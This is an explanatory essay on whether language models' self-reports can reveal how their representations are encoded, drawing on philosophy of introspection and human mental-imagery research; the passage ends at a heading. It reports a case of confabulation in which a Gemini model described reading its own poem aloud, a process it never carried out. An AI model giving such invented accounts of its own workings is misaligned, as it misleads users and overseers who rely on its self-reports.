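# Whether a Language Model's Self-Reports Can Reveal the Format of Its Representations

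## Content, format and self-report

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about themselves. Such an answer is a self-report, which is a statement a system makes about its own states or workings, whatever the statement's source. A person can usually report what she is thinking about, but she cannot tell by introspection which neurons are firing or how their firing represents the thought. Whether language models have the same limit is an open question. It belongs partly to philosophy and partly to interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally.

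Suppose a user asks a model what day comes after Monday, and it answers "Tuesday". The answer names a day but doesn't show how the network encoded that day, and many encodings could have produced it. The network might represent the day as a position on a circle, between Monday and Wednesday. It might give Tuesday its own code, unrelated to the codes for other days. Or it might use a list of features, such as "working day" and "early in the week". Researchers have had to look inside networks to find out, and their understanding is still changing. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days in calendar order around a circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the circle behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous ring.

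### Content, vehicle and format

A representation is about something, and what it is about is its content. The vehicle is the thing that carries the content, such as a firing pattern in a brain or a vector (a list of numbers) in a network. The format is how the vehicle encodes the content.

Suppose it is 20 degrees in Oslo. A mercury thermometer in the city, the sentence "It is 20 degrees in Oslo" and a weather map with Oslo shaded orange all carry that information. They have the same content but different vehicles: a column of mercury, a string of characters and a patch of ink. They also differ in format. The thermometer represents one magnitude with another, so a slightly taller column means slightly warmer air. The sentence doesn't work this way, since "20" looks about as much like "80" as it does like "21". The map uses position for place and colour for temperature. The implementation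 is the physical material, so replacing the mercury with dyed alcohol would change the thermometer's implementation but not its format.

In *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023) distinguish a representation's vehicle from its incidental physical properties by asking which properties the user of the representation responds to. The printed shapes and colours of a map count as part of the vehicle, but the type of paper does not. In a brain, firing rates probably count, but the colour of the neurons does not.

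Format matters because it determines which operations are easy. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani discuss female baboons, which track a rank order among families and another within each family. If a baboon's brain stores the hierarchy in something like a family tree, then moving one animal to a new place changes all of its relations at once. If the brain stores something like sentences ("X outranks Y", "X outranks Z"), it has to update each one separately. Two animals could know the same facts and still differ in how fast they adjust and which mistakes they make. So format can affect behaviour, although such an effect is very different from a report of the format.

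Philosophers disagree about what determines a representation's format. Some tie it to the kind of content, some to the properties of the vehicle, and some to the rule that maps one onto the other. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani take the vehicle view. They hold that a format consists of the values a vehicle can take and the limits that one vehicle's value places on the values of others. They also warn against using maps and sentences as models for what happens inside a head or a network. Their example is the place cells of the hippocampus, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular spot. People often describe these cells as a map, but neighbouring cells do not represent neighbouring places, the links between cells are probabilistic, and the same system seems to help with non-spatial tasks. The warning also applies to self-reports. If a model said that it stores something "like a map",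 we would still have to work out what would make the statement true.

The common interpretability term "feature" causes a similar confusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that researchers use it both for a component inside a model and for the property in the world that the component stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A model's report that it has the Golden Gate Bridge in mind names a feature in the second sense and gives no information about the component.

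### How a transformer produces an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. The list at a given layer and text position is called an activation. Engels and colleagues write it as x with one index for the position and another for the layer.

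Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. Most of the computation at a position uses only that position's list, and only attention copies in information from earlier positions. After the last layer, the network converts the final list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program uses those scores to pick one token and appends it to the text, and the calculation runs again for the next token.

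One can picture an activation as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. On a common hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in that space, and an activation is a sum of a few of them:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Here each v is the direction for a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. For an angry sentence about Tuesday, the sum might include a large amount of the anger direction and a moderate amount of the Tuesday direction. Engels and colleagues accept the sum but argue that some features, such as those arranged in a circle, need more than one dimension.

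There may be no single format to report. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, argues that transformers contain several kinds of vehicle. Directions carry content, and so do the distances between activations, because attention compares activations and uses those distances. Some codes are purely nominal, like certain ways of splitting text into tokens, where the relations among the codes mirror nothing in the world. To answer "what format do you think in?" honestly, a model might first have to ask which part of the network the question concerns.

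A language model processes the question "What are you thinking?" the same way it processes any other question. The text becomes tokens, the tokens pass through the layers, and the model produces its reply one token at a time. The standard design has no separate unit for inspecting internal states. However, attention lets the model draw on its earlier computation as it writes an answer, so a state could influence a report about that state. The model uses this same route for every other sentence it writes, so the route's existence shows very little about self-report.

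### Four grades of report

A self-report could be about several different things, and it helps to separate them before looking at any evidence.

| Grade | What the report states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Content | What the representation is about | "I am thinking about Tuesday." |
| 2. Coding scheme | The way the vehicle encodes the content | "I encode the days as positions on a circle." |
| 3. Strength and location | How strong the vehicle is, and where it sits | "The Tuesday signal is strong and sits in the middle layers." |
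| 4. Exact coordinates | The numbers or units themselves | "At layer 16 the first two values are 0.31 and −1.20." |

A model can succeed at one grade without succeeding at the grades before it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models can notice an artificial disturbance in their activations without reliably identifying what it was about, which is some success at grade 3 without grade 1. A report of strength also does not settle the coding scheme, just as someone can see that a column of mercury is tall without knowing that height stands for temperature. Later evidence bears on different grades, and a result at one cannot replace a result at another.

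### Introspection and privileged access

Philosophers usually use "introspection" for a way of learning that works only for one's own current or very recent mental states. Many add that it must be fairly direct and must detect a state that already existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), learning about one's mind from a psychology book or from one's face in a mirror does not count.

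Definitions of introspection in language models vary widely in strictness. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a deliberately light definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. They applied it to two cases involving Google's Gemini models. In one, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described a creative process that included reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. This is confabulation, a sincere-sounding explanation that is not based on the process it claims to describe. Comșa and Shanahan attribute it to imitation of the many human accounts of writing in the training data.

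Their other case concerned temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the sampling program picks tokens. Gemini correctly judged from the style of its own text that its temperature was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal example of introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They compare it to a person announcing that she has a fever after reading a thermometer that someone else used on her while she slept, which anyone else could have read too. When they asked four models to write a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always called their temperature high, and after a "factual" sentence they called it low, whatever the real setting was. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's.

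The fever case lacks privileged access. For humans, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means being in a better position than anyone else to know one's own mental states. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, give the example of hunger, which a hungry person knows directly while others have to rely on her face, her words or a medical measurement. In their version for models, a model has privileged access to a quantity if an observer with only its input and output texts cannot reliably recover that quantity, but the model can because its internal states encode it. Researchers disagree about how much privileged access today's models have. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results as mixed. In one experiment it covers, a fine-tuned model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records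 of that behaviour did. In another, models' judgments about grammar tracked their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models.

Some researchers require more than access. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions. The report must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The state must influence the report inside the network, not through words the model has already written. The model must also register the fact about its state before putting it into words. This last condition fails if an experimenter stimulates a network until it is bound to say "love" and it completes the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love". Lindsey did not try to demonstrate that condition directly, and later work, such as *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*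 (2026), has looked for stricter tests.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) explains why the last condition is so hard to establish. Every computation in a language model uses its internal states. Even labelling a film review as positive involves reading out an internal state, which is not considered introspection. The paper compares an ordinary computer program, which uses the values in its memory, with a reflective program, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. For example, a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activations grow too large would be easy to mistake for self-monitoring.

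A middle position is the most useful for a question about encoding. Introspection here means a self-report, or the judgement behind it, that is caused by the state it describes and not only by general knowledge or by observing outputs. This definition excludes the temperature guess but does not require a representation of a representation, because information about format could reach the output without one. Singh and colleagues' stricter condition matters more for deciding whether to credit a model with self-awareness.

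### Why a true statement is not enough

Lindsey gives the example of a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model". The description is true, but it comes from training and not from the model examining its own architecture. The model would give the same description if someone had swapped the architecture for another without telling it.

Statements about format have the same weakness, but it is harder to spot. Language models train on published papers, including some that describe how language models encode weekdays. A model could therefore repeat from these papers that it represents the days on a circle, and readers could mistake this for introspection. Similarly, a neuroscientist can correctly say that her hippocampus contains place cells, but she knows this only from other people's experiments. The model's answer would also become outdated as the literature changed.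 A model whose training data ended before Gupta and colleagues published their results in October 2026 would have had good reason, based on the earlier papers, to describe a continuous ring.

The question can now be put exactly. Could any self-report carry information about the coding scheme, the strength and location, or the exact coordinates of a representation, and how would anyone tell? Let R be the report, F the fact about encoding, C the content and X the prompt. The report carries information about the encoding if, with content and prompt held fixed, a change in F changes the probabilities of different reports. In the notation of information theory:

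I(R; F | C, X) > 0

A sentence memorised from a paper fails this test, because F can vary while the sentence stays the same. Passing the test is not enough to make a statement a report, however. A drunk man who insists in slurred speech that he is sober reveals information about his blood alcohol without reporting it. In a real report, what the model states must change to match the code, from "circle" to "list" when the code changes from a circle to a list. Privileged access also requires that an observer with the model's other outputs be unable to work out the same thing.

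A definition of introspection can rule out some self-reports before anyone has tested them. Song and colleagues remark in a footnote that a shortcut to the value of a single neuron would intuitively not count as introspection, because such a state is too "low level", and that one could amend their definition to exclude it. That may be a sensible use of the word, but it would also rule out many reports of exact coordinates. It is better to test first whether the information reaches the model's reports, and then decide whether to call it introspection.

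The test requires some independent knowledge of the encoding and a way to change it while keeping the content the same. This is fairly easy for strength, since an experimenter can add a vector to a model's activations and vary its size. The test is much harder to run for the coding scheme. The experimenter would need two networks, or two versions of one network, that represent Tuesday in different codes, and would then have to show that the code was the only relevant difference between them.

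## The argument that introspection reveals content and not format

Philosophers have long debated a human version of this question, mostly using the example of inner speech, the silent talking to oneself that many people notice while they think. Someone planning a trip to the shop may notice herself silently saying "bananas, coffee, bread". She might conclude that she thinks in English, a claim about the format of her thoughts.

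Machery (2004), in *You Don't Know How you Think*, argues that inner speech doesn't support this conclusion. His target is an argument for sententialism, the view that people think in some language. His reasoning has five steps:

1. People hear sentences in their heads when they think.
2. These sentences are the content of auditory or articulatory images, meaning imagined sounds or imagined movements of speaking.
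3. Sententialism is a claim about the vehicles of thought.
4. What an image is about does not settle what the vehicles of thought are like.
5. So inner speech does not show that thought is linguistic.

A phone recording works the same way. If Maria says "Oscar is a good dog" into her phone, the phone stores the English sentence as a series of numbers. Anyone who plays the recording back learns which sentence she said but nothing about the file format. Machery draws the general conclusion from inner speech that introspection does not tell us how we think.

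### Testing the steps

Most people will accept that they hear sentences in their heads, though perhaps not all the time. Vicente and Martinez Manrique, in *Inner Speech*, cite studies in which inner speech occupied about a quarter of waking life and others in which it occupied 75% or more. Some people also report having a definite thought without any words, images or other symbols, which psychologists call unsymbolized thinking. So the argument starts from a fact about only some thinking.

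Langland-Hassan, in *Inner Speech and Metacognition*, collects evidence that inner speech involves sounds, and most of it doesn't depend on how inner speech feels. People can silently judge whether two written words rhyme. In a memory experiment that Baddeley published in 1966, people correctly recalled lists of similar-sounding words ("man, cat, cap, map, can") about 10% of the time, compared with about 80% for lists of dissimilar words ("pit, day, cow, pen, sup"). Words with similar meanings ("huge, big, long, wide, tall") caused little trouble. Some patients with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can no longer judge rhymes silently and say they have lost their inner speech too.

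The memory result also reveals a little about encoding, since it suggests that people hold a list of words in memory partly by their sound. But Baddeley learned this from their mistakes, not from anything they told him about their memories.

The most disputed step is the claim that the sentences are only the content of images. Langland-Hassan defends a similar claim. A person can picture a jet engine or the words "jet engine" on a page. Both are visual images, but one is about a machine and the other is about letters. Similarly, she can imagine the roar of an engine or the sound of somebody saying "jet engine". On this view, inner speech is imagery of spoken words.

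Many philosophers hold instead that inner speech is real but silent speech. Gregory's *Introduction to the Symposium on Inner Speech* asks readers to say "I think, therefore I am" silently and consider whether the sentence was true at that moment. It could only have been true if they had really uttered a sentence and not just imagined the sound of one. Gregory used to defend the real-speech view but has given it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) lists Machery himself among its later defenders. Machery's position may have changed less than this suggests. On one influential theory of language production, a speaker begins with a message that isn't yet in any natural language and then finds words for it. Silent speech could work the same way, in which case it would be real speech expressing a thought in some other format.

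Two other theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would weaken the argument more if true. Bermúdez holds that inner speech has a sound-like quality without representing any sounds. That quality would then seem to belong to the vehicle, so a person who noticed it would be noticing something about the vehicle. Gauker holds that inner speech consists of silent brain events that are themselves words of the speaker's language, and that the sounds people seem to hear are separate images of those events. The images would wrongly represent the events as having sound, but they would represent the words correctly. If Gauker is correct, the shopper who says she thinks in English has accurately reported the format of her thoughts.

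But she could not tell from the images alone that Gauker is correct, because they would sound the same to her if her thoughts had some other format and the English words only accompanied them. She would have to rely on Gauker's separate arguments that conceptual thought takes place in a natural language.

The other steps are safer. Sententialism concerns vehicles almost by definition. The content of an image also doesn't settle the format of thought, though it might count as evidence when combined with other findings. For instance, if blocking people's inner speech also stopped them from reasoning, that would make it more likely that the words were part of the reasoning.

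### Inner speech as a vehicle of thought

Some philosophers, including Carruthers in 1996, have claimed that the words of inner speech do carry thoughts. According to Vicente and Martinez Manrique, Carruthers began with the introspective observation that people sometimes seem to think in a natural language, and argued that we should take this at face value. Machery rejects this inference.

In earlier work, Bermúdez gave a less direct argument. To check her own reasoning, a person has to think about her own thoughts. Bermúdez holds that this requires a vehicle that can express whole propositions and is open to introspection. The purely mental language that some cognitive scientists believe in would not be open to introspection, so only sentences of a natural language are left. The requirement that the vehicle be open to introspection is questionable. A person who wonders whether capital punishment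 is wrong needs access to what she thinks, but it isn't obvious why she would also need access to the vehicle that carries the thought.

Frankish's reply is better because it relies on what inner speech does rather than how it seems. Suppose a woman gets a party invitation from a colleague. She silently asks herself "What will it be like?", and the question brings back memories of earlier parties. These memories lead her to say to herself "Henry will probably be there", and then "I can't face that; I won't go". According to Frankish, she would not have reached the decision in this way without the silent sentences, so they are part of her thinking.

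Vicente and Martinez Manrique raise two problems for the idea that inner speech encodes conscious thoughts. First, it leaves out much of what people report. Inner speech often consists of fragments such as "the meeting!", which don't express a complete proposition, and unsymbolized thinking has no words at all. Second, even a full sentence usually depends on context for its meaning, so the thought contains more than the words do. Carruthers later came to treat language as a tool for conscious thinking rather than its vehicle.

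Langland-Hassan extends Machery's point into an argument against several of these theorists. He argues that no single brain state could have the right causes and effects to represent both the sound of a sentence and its meaning. For example, a state that represents the sound of "Jones deserves justice" should help with judgments about rhyme, while a state that represents its meaning should help with judgments about Jones.

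He also considers whether the mind could attach the meaning to the sound, as vision seems to attach "dog" to a brown shape. This works for vision because the brown thing is a dog, but the sound "dog" belongs to a word, not to a dog. The mind could instead attach something like "means that Jones deserves justice" to the sound, but then the state would be about an utterance and not about Jones. This would be awkward for Frankish, who holds that people form some beliefs by accepting what they say in inner speech. A person who accepted "capital punishment is impermissible" would only be accepting a claim about what certain words mean.

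Langland-Hassan concludes that if inner speech has meaning, it consists of two states that occur together. One represents the sound of an English sentence but is not itself in English. The other represents Jones as deserving justice, and nothing about inner speech shows the format of this second state. People feel that they think in English because the sounds of English accompany their thoughts. The same reasoning applies to Jackendoff's claim that we become aware of thought only in linguistic form, and to Clark's claim that putting a thought into a sentence turns it into an object we can examine. Langland-Hassan adds in a note that the thoughts might still be in English, but he objects that these theorists haven't given a good reason to believe it.

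The claim that one state cannot carry both sound and meaning is open to doubt. Philosophers call the question of how one state could carry both the binding problem, and have proposed several solutions. In an artificial network, if an activation is a sum of many directions, one list of numbers could hold both the spelling of a word and its meaning, with different later parts of the network using each. That could count as one vehicle or two, depending on how one counts, but in either case access to the spelling would not show how the network encoded the meaning.

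A language model differs from a person in that, when it writes out its reasoning before answering, the network reads those English sentences back in, so they are vehicles for at least part of the reasoning. A model that says "I worked this out in English" could be right about those sentences. But anyone who can see the text could say the same, so the statement doesn't require privileged access. It also doesn't describe how the activations encode anything between one word and the next.

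### Transparent and opaque states

In *Dretske on transparency*, Metzinger (2019) calls a conscious state transparent when a person can introspect only its content and not the properties of its vehicle. The word usually means nearly the opposite in discussions of AI, where a transparent system is one whose workings people can inspect. Metzinger's sense resembles the transparency of a clean window, through which a person sees a bird outside but not the glass. The idea goes back at least to G. E. Moore, who observed in 1903 that when we try to examine a sensation of blue, we find only the blue.

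According to Metzinger, a mental state is transparent because attention cannot reach the earlier stages of processing in the brain, some of which run too fast. The person is aware of only the finished result, so she feels in direct contact with the world. On this account transparency comes in degrees. The more of the earlier stages she can attend to, the more opaque the state becomes, and the more she experiences it as something her own mind has made.

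Deliberate thinking is fairly opaque. Someone doing mental arithmetic is aware of building up an answer and knows that it may be wrong. A lucid dreamer knows that the scene around her is a dream. The same state can also become more or less opaque over time. In one of Metzinger's examples, a man feels certain that his partner is cheating on him, and the feeling seems like a direct perception of a fact. Then he begins to suspect that it comes from painful experiences in his past. After that, the feeling alternates between seeming to show him the world and seeming to be a product of his own mind.

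Afterimages, which Metzinger lists as opaque, are a good test of whether opaque states reveal their format. Suppose a woman stares at a bright red square for half a minute and then looks at a white wall. She sees a greenish patch that moves when she moves her eyes. She probably takes the patch to be an effect of her own vision rather than a stain on the wall, which is more than she would learn from an ordinary transparent experience of a green patch.

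But she doesn't learn how her visual system encodes green, such as whether it uses separate cells for each colour or the same cells firing at different rates. A vision scientist could use the patch's colour as evidence about the code, but only with a theory and controlled experiments. In terms of the four grades of report, the woman can describe the content and can work out roughly where the effect comes from, because the patch follows her gaze, but she can't describe the coding scheme.

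Blurred vision is similar. When a man takes off his glasses, the print on a page looks fuzzy, but he knows that his vision, rather than the print, has become less precise. One could say that he has noticed a property of the vehicle, or that the content has become vaguer, since his vision now leaves open exactly where the edges are. Under either description, he doesn't find out how his brain represents an edge.

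People may learn even less from opacity than Metzinger thinks. *What is transparency?*, a critique of his account, argues that a person can be sensitive to earlier steps of processing without taking what she experiences to be a simulation. She may just notice gaps, or feel that something is incomplete or odd. If so, people cannot always tell that an opaque state is a representation, let alone what kind.

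Metzinger also discusses Güzeldere's objection to the view, held by some philosophers, that introspection is a kind of inner perception that scans the states of the brain. Güzeldere argued that such a scanner would detect only the properties of vehicles and could never reveal their content, just as a person who reads no Chinese could measure every stroke on a page without learning what the text is about. People are generally much better at reporting what they are thinking about than at reporting anything about their neurons, so human introspection probably doesn't work this way.

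An artificial system might be able to respond to the vehicles of its representations, meaning the internal states that carry their content. Lederman and Mahowald found that models can notice a disturbance without reliably identifying it, which is roughly what one would expect from a mechanism that responds to vehicles. Transparency in Metzinger's full sense is a property of conscious states, and he says that technical systems don't have it. But part of his account applies to language models whether or not they are conscious, because one can still ask which stages of a model's processing can affect the words of its report.

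### Shakey and the design of self-reports

Dennett treated this as an engineering question in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). His example was Shakey, a robot that Nils Nilsson and colleagues built at the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s. Shakey moved around rooms that contained boxes, ramps and pyramids, and it could push a box when someone typed a command. Its camera supplied a long string of zeros and ones. A program found the boundaries between light and dark regions, reduced them to lines, and classified the corners where the lines met. Some types of corner indicated a box.

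The researchers could watch these stages on a monitor, where a dark blur gained an outline. But Shakey sorted boxes just as well with the monitor unplugged, and nothing inside the robot looked at pictures.

Dennett then imagined asking Shakey how it tells boxes from pyramids. It might describe at great length how it searches strings of digits for certain patterns. It might say that it draws lines around the light and dark regions in its mind's eye and looks at the corners. Or it might say that it has no idea and that some things just look like boxes. Engineers could build Shakey to give any of these answers without changing how it sorts boxes. The depth of the answer would depend on how much of the processing they connected to the part of the machine that produces words. They might connect very little, because a detailed answer takes time and most users wouldn't want one.

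The answer about the mind's eye shows that a partly informative report can still go wrong. Shakey does find lines and check corners, but it has arrays of numbers and no inner screen. Whether those arrays count as pictures depends on how the programs use them. Psychologists have debated the same question about human mental pictures.

A true answer would not be enough either, since an engineer could store the sentence "I look at the corners" and have Shakey print it whatever method it was using. But the engineer could easily make the answer depend on the method by having each program log the type of code it used whenever it ran, and having another program turn the log into English. The robot could then report its coding scheme, and with a more detailed log it could report exact numbers.

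Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, take a similar engineering approach to minds in general. They begin with a "minimal mind", which has perceptions, beliefs and desires but no introspection, and ask what one could add to it. They count a process as introspection if it represents the system's current mental states in a way the system can use to control its behaviour as it acts. For example, a woman introspects in this sense if she notices that she is badly tempted to start an argument and so leaves the room.

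The added mechanism could be direct, like a mercury thermometer responding to the temperature around it, or very indirect, like a weather app that shows the temperature after many intermediate steps. Its output could resemble a belief or a sensation. The rest of the mind might be able to adjust how the mechanism works, or might have no influence over it. Kammerer and Frankish warn that because human introspection is the only kind we know from the inside, we can easily mistake its features for features that any introspection must have.

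Their definition doesn't specify which facts about a mental state the mechanism must represent, so it seems to leave room for facts about format. They exclude a scientist who studies her own mind with a brain scanner because, with current technology, a scan wouldn't usually give her information in time to guide what she is doing. This reason would not exclude the robot with the log, since a computer program could read its own memory in a fraction of a second.

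The robot's statement about its code would be just as accurate if we didn't call it introspection, as some would not. Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, argues that Kammerer and Frankish's definition of the word is too general to mark out a research programme. Song and colleagues' remark about single neurons supports a similar objection.

### Three different limits

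The claim that introspection reveals content and not format could mean at least three things, and the arguments support them to very different degrees.

The weakest version is that introspection does not reveal format by itself, so a person who knows what she is thinking about cannot tell from that alone how her brain encodes it. Machery's argument supports this version well. Even on theories that would make the shopper right about thinking in English, further argument is needed to show that she is right.

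Machery draws the stronger, general lesson that human introspection never reveals format, but inner speech is only one case, and other kinds of mental state might be different. Metzinger's account would explain why this limit exists, and the afterimage suggests that it holds even for states that people recognise as products of their own minds. Still, this is a claim about how human brains happen to work, and testing it requires comparing what people say about their mental states with independent evidence of how the brain encodes them.

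These arguments don't support the strongest version of the claim, that no system could ever report its own format, and the robot with the log is a counterexample to it. Metzinger discusses a proposal by Limanowski and Friston that some states are transparent by necessity. They argue that a person can never introspectively attend to her beliefs about what she is currently doing, because those beliefs direct her attention. But the proposal depends on a particular theory of the brain and covers only one class of beliefs.

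No finite system could describe the format of all its representations, because each report would itself use a representation whose format needed another report. The system could still describe the format of any one representation, such as its code for Tuesday. A separate problem is that two networks can encode things differently and still produce identical outputs, including identical self-reports.

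Shakey's engineers could have decided what it was able to say about itself. A standard language model has no log of its own codes, and training, rather than an engineer's decision, determines any connection between its activations and its statements about them. Training mostly rewards the model for producing the right words, regardless of the code it used.

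## Human reports about mental images

Much of the evidence comparing people's reports with independent measurements of the brain concerns mental imagery, the experience of seeing something in the mind's eye. Suppose someone asks a woman how many windows are on the front of her house. She pictures the house, counts, and answers "seven". In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists and philosophers argued about what kind of representation lets people do this, in what became known as the imagery debate.

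The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn held that mental images represent things the way pictures do, while the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn held that they represent things the way sentences do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Mental Imagery*, Nanay illustrates the difference with a red apple on a green table. Many parts of a picture of this scene show part of the scene, but most fragments of the sentence "There is a red apple on a green table", such as "is a" or "on a", don't describe any part of it.

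Both theories allow that the woman has the experience of seeing her house. Kosslyn's theory is that she inspects something picture-like, while Pylyshyn's is that her mind works from something more like a description. She would say "I saw the house and counted the windows" in either case, so we can't use her report to decide between them.

Thomas, in an older entry of the same title in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates three meanings of "mental image": the experience of seeming to see something, a picture-like representation that causes the experience, and a representation of any kind that causes it. Hardly anyone now denies that people have the experience, but whether a picture-like representation causes it is controversial. The woman's report is good evidence only for the experience, though the phrase "mental image" makes this easy to miss. Machery similarly argued that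 hearing sentences in one's head is not evidence that thought is linguistic.

People often conclude that a mental image is a picture because they attribute properties of the imagined object to its representation. Someone who imagines an elephant beside a mouse may say that the elephant takes up more of her image. The elephant is larger in the imagined scene, but its representation need not take up more of her brain. The word "whale" is shorter than "caterpillar", and a phone can store photographs of both animals in files of the same size. Similarly, imagining a green apple doesn't require green neurons. A representation can share some properties with what it represents, as a map shares the layout of a city, but one has to examine the representation itself to find out which.

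The researchers may have relied on their own experience too. Nanay describes a 2003 study in which Reisberg asked philosophers and psychologists about the debate and about their own imagery. Those with vivid images tended to favour the picture theory, and those with less vivid images were more likely to favour the sentence theory. It is more likely that many researchers treated how imagery seemed to them as evidence of its format than that each group was right about its own minds, because both theories were about human minds in general.

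### Rotation and scanning

Response times offered evidence that didn't depend on anyone's description of an image. Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed an object made of ten cubes, joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. Half of the pairs showed the same object at angles that differed by 0 to 180 degrees, in steps of 20. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so participants couldn't just look for a feature that only one object had. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", as fast as they could without making mistakes.

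Participants were correct 96.8% of the time. They took about one second to match objects shown at the same angle and four to six seconds, depending on the person, when the angles differed by 180 degrees. In between, the time rose in a straight line, with an average slope equivalent to turning the object about 60 degrees per second. Turning an object in depth, which changes the drawing in complicated ways, took no longer than turning the flat drawing on the page.

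All eight participants said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other. They said they couldn't do this above a certain speed and that turning about any axis was equally easy. Shepard and Metzler advised caution about such reports, but the response times agreed with the reports, so the participants had probably said something true about how they did the task. But they described a process, and they could have noticed the speed limit just from how long the large turns took.

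A process can leave the format open. Imagine two computer programs that store each object as a list of coordinates for its corners, which is not much like a picture. The first program turns the object by one degree, checks for a match, and repeats, so it needs twice as long for 80 degrees as for 40. The second program works out the angle θ between the objects and moves every corner in a single calculation. For a turn on the page, it would use:

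x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ

y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ

The second program's shortcut takes the same time for any angle. Both programs use the same format, but only the first produces a straight line like the one in the experiment. The line therefore suggests that people go through intermediate positions, whatever format they use. A supporter of the picture theory could add that the theory explains why people don't take the shortcut, which counts slightly in its favour.

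According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other researchers argued that participants compare the objects piece by piece rather than rotating a whole image, and one doubted that the task involves imagery at all, since nobody had told the participants to use it. The participants' own accounts partly fit the piecemeal view. For the mirror-image pairs, they typically described lining up one end of the two objects and then finding that the other ends didn't match. *Aphantasia reimagined* (Phillips, 2025) also cites studies of mental rotation in people blind from birth. They presumably imagine how the objects feel, so good performance on a rotation task doesn't require a visual format.

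Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, used response times to study distance in mental images. In one of their four experiments, people memorised a map of a fictional island with seven landmarks. They then pictured the map and concentrated on one landmark. When they heard the name of another, they scanned to it in their image and pressed a button when they reached it. Across the experiments, people took longer to scan longer distances, even when the same amount of material lay in between, and longer to scan images they had pictured as larger. Distance didn't affect response times when people didn't have to consult the image to answer.

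The experiments showed that people take longer to scan between places they picture as farther apart. A simple sentence theory wouldn't predict this, because "The hut is 12 centimetres from the well" takes no longer to read than "The hut is 2 centimetres from the well". But places that someone pictures as farther apart need not be represented farther apart in her brain. A program that moves a pointer through a list of coordinates, one unit at a time, would also take longer to cover greater distances.

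Pylyshyn replied that people know, at least implicitly, that looking from one object to another takes longer when the objects are farther apart. When asked to scan an imagined map, they may use this knowledge to simulate what seeing the map would be like, and so wait longer to press the button when the objects are farther apart. In that case, as Borst and Kosslyn (2008) put the objection, the response times would be evidence only of what people believe about seeing, not of the underlying representation.

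Borst and Kosslyn compared scanning in imagery with scanning in perception. Scanning time rose with distance at comparable rates in three tasks, although in one experiment people scanned more slowly when they had to build the image from long-term memory. In both experiments, scanning rates in perception correlated strongly with scanning rates in imagery. If this means that people who scan real displays quickly also scan imagined ones quickly, Pylyshyn would have to suppose that people know roughly how fast they themselves scan. They might, but it seems more likely that imagery and perception share some mechanisms. The result still doesn't show which format they share.

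### What brain imaging added

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen, let researchers study the brain activity itself. Much of this work has focused on early visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that handles the first stages of vision. It is laid out like the retina, so neighbouring patches respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. Nanay explains that when someone looks at a triangle, the active neurons in this region form a roughly triangular pattern, and that merely visualising a triangle produces a similar one.

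Researchers can also train a program to tell from a brain scan which of several patterns someone is imagining, which is called decoding. *Cortical excitability controls the strength of mental imagery* describes studies that decoded imagined content from early visual cortex and then cross-decoded it. In cross-decoding, researchers train the program on scans of people looking at patterns and test it on scans of people imagining them. If the program succeeds, seeing and imagining probably use similar codes in that region.

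Nanay thinks mental imagery clearly has a picture-like format by some definitions. On one of these, a picture-like representation uses magnitudes to represent magnitudes, as the height of a column of mercury represents temperature. But there are many definitions, and Nanay doubts that the two sides of the debate had a substantive disagreement. Several psychologists and neuroscientists, including Kosslyn, have declared the debate over. Activity in visual cortex also may not indicate a visual format. Phillips cites an experiment in which researchers could decode from blindfolded people's early visual cortex what kind of sound they were hearing or imagining.

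So people who say that their mental images are like pictures may be partly right about the format, but they did not learn this by introspection. A woman who pictures a triangle can describe its corners, but she cannot tell from the image that the active neurons in her visual cortex also form a triangle. Researchers needed a scanner and knowledge of how the visual cortex is laid out to discover that.

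### People who report no images

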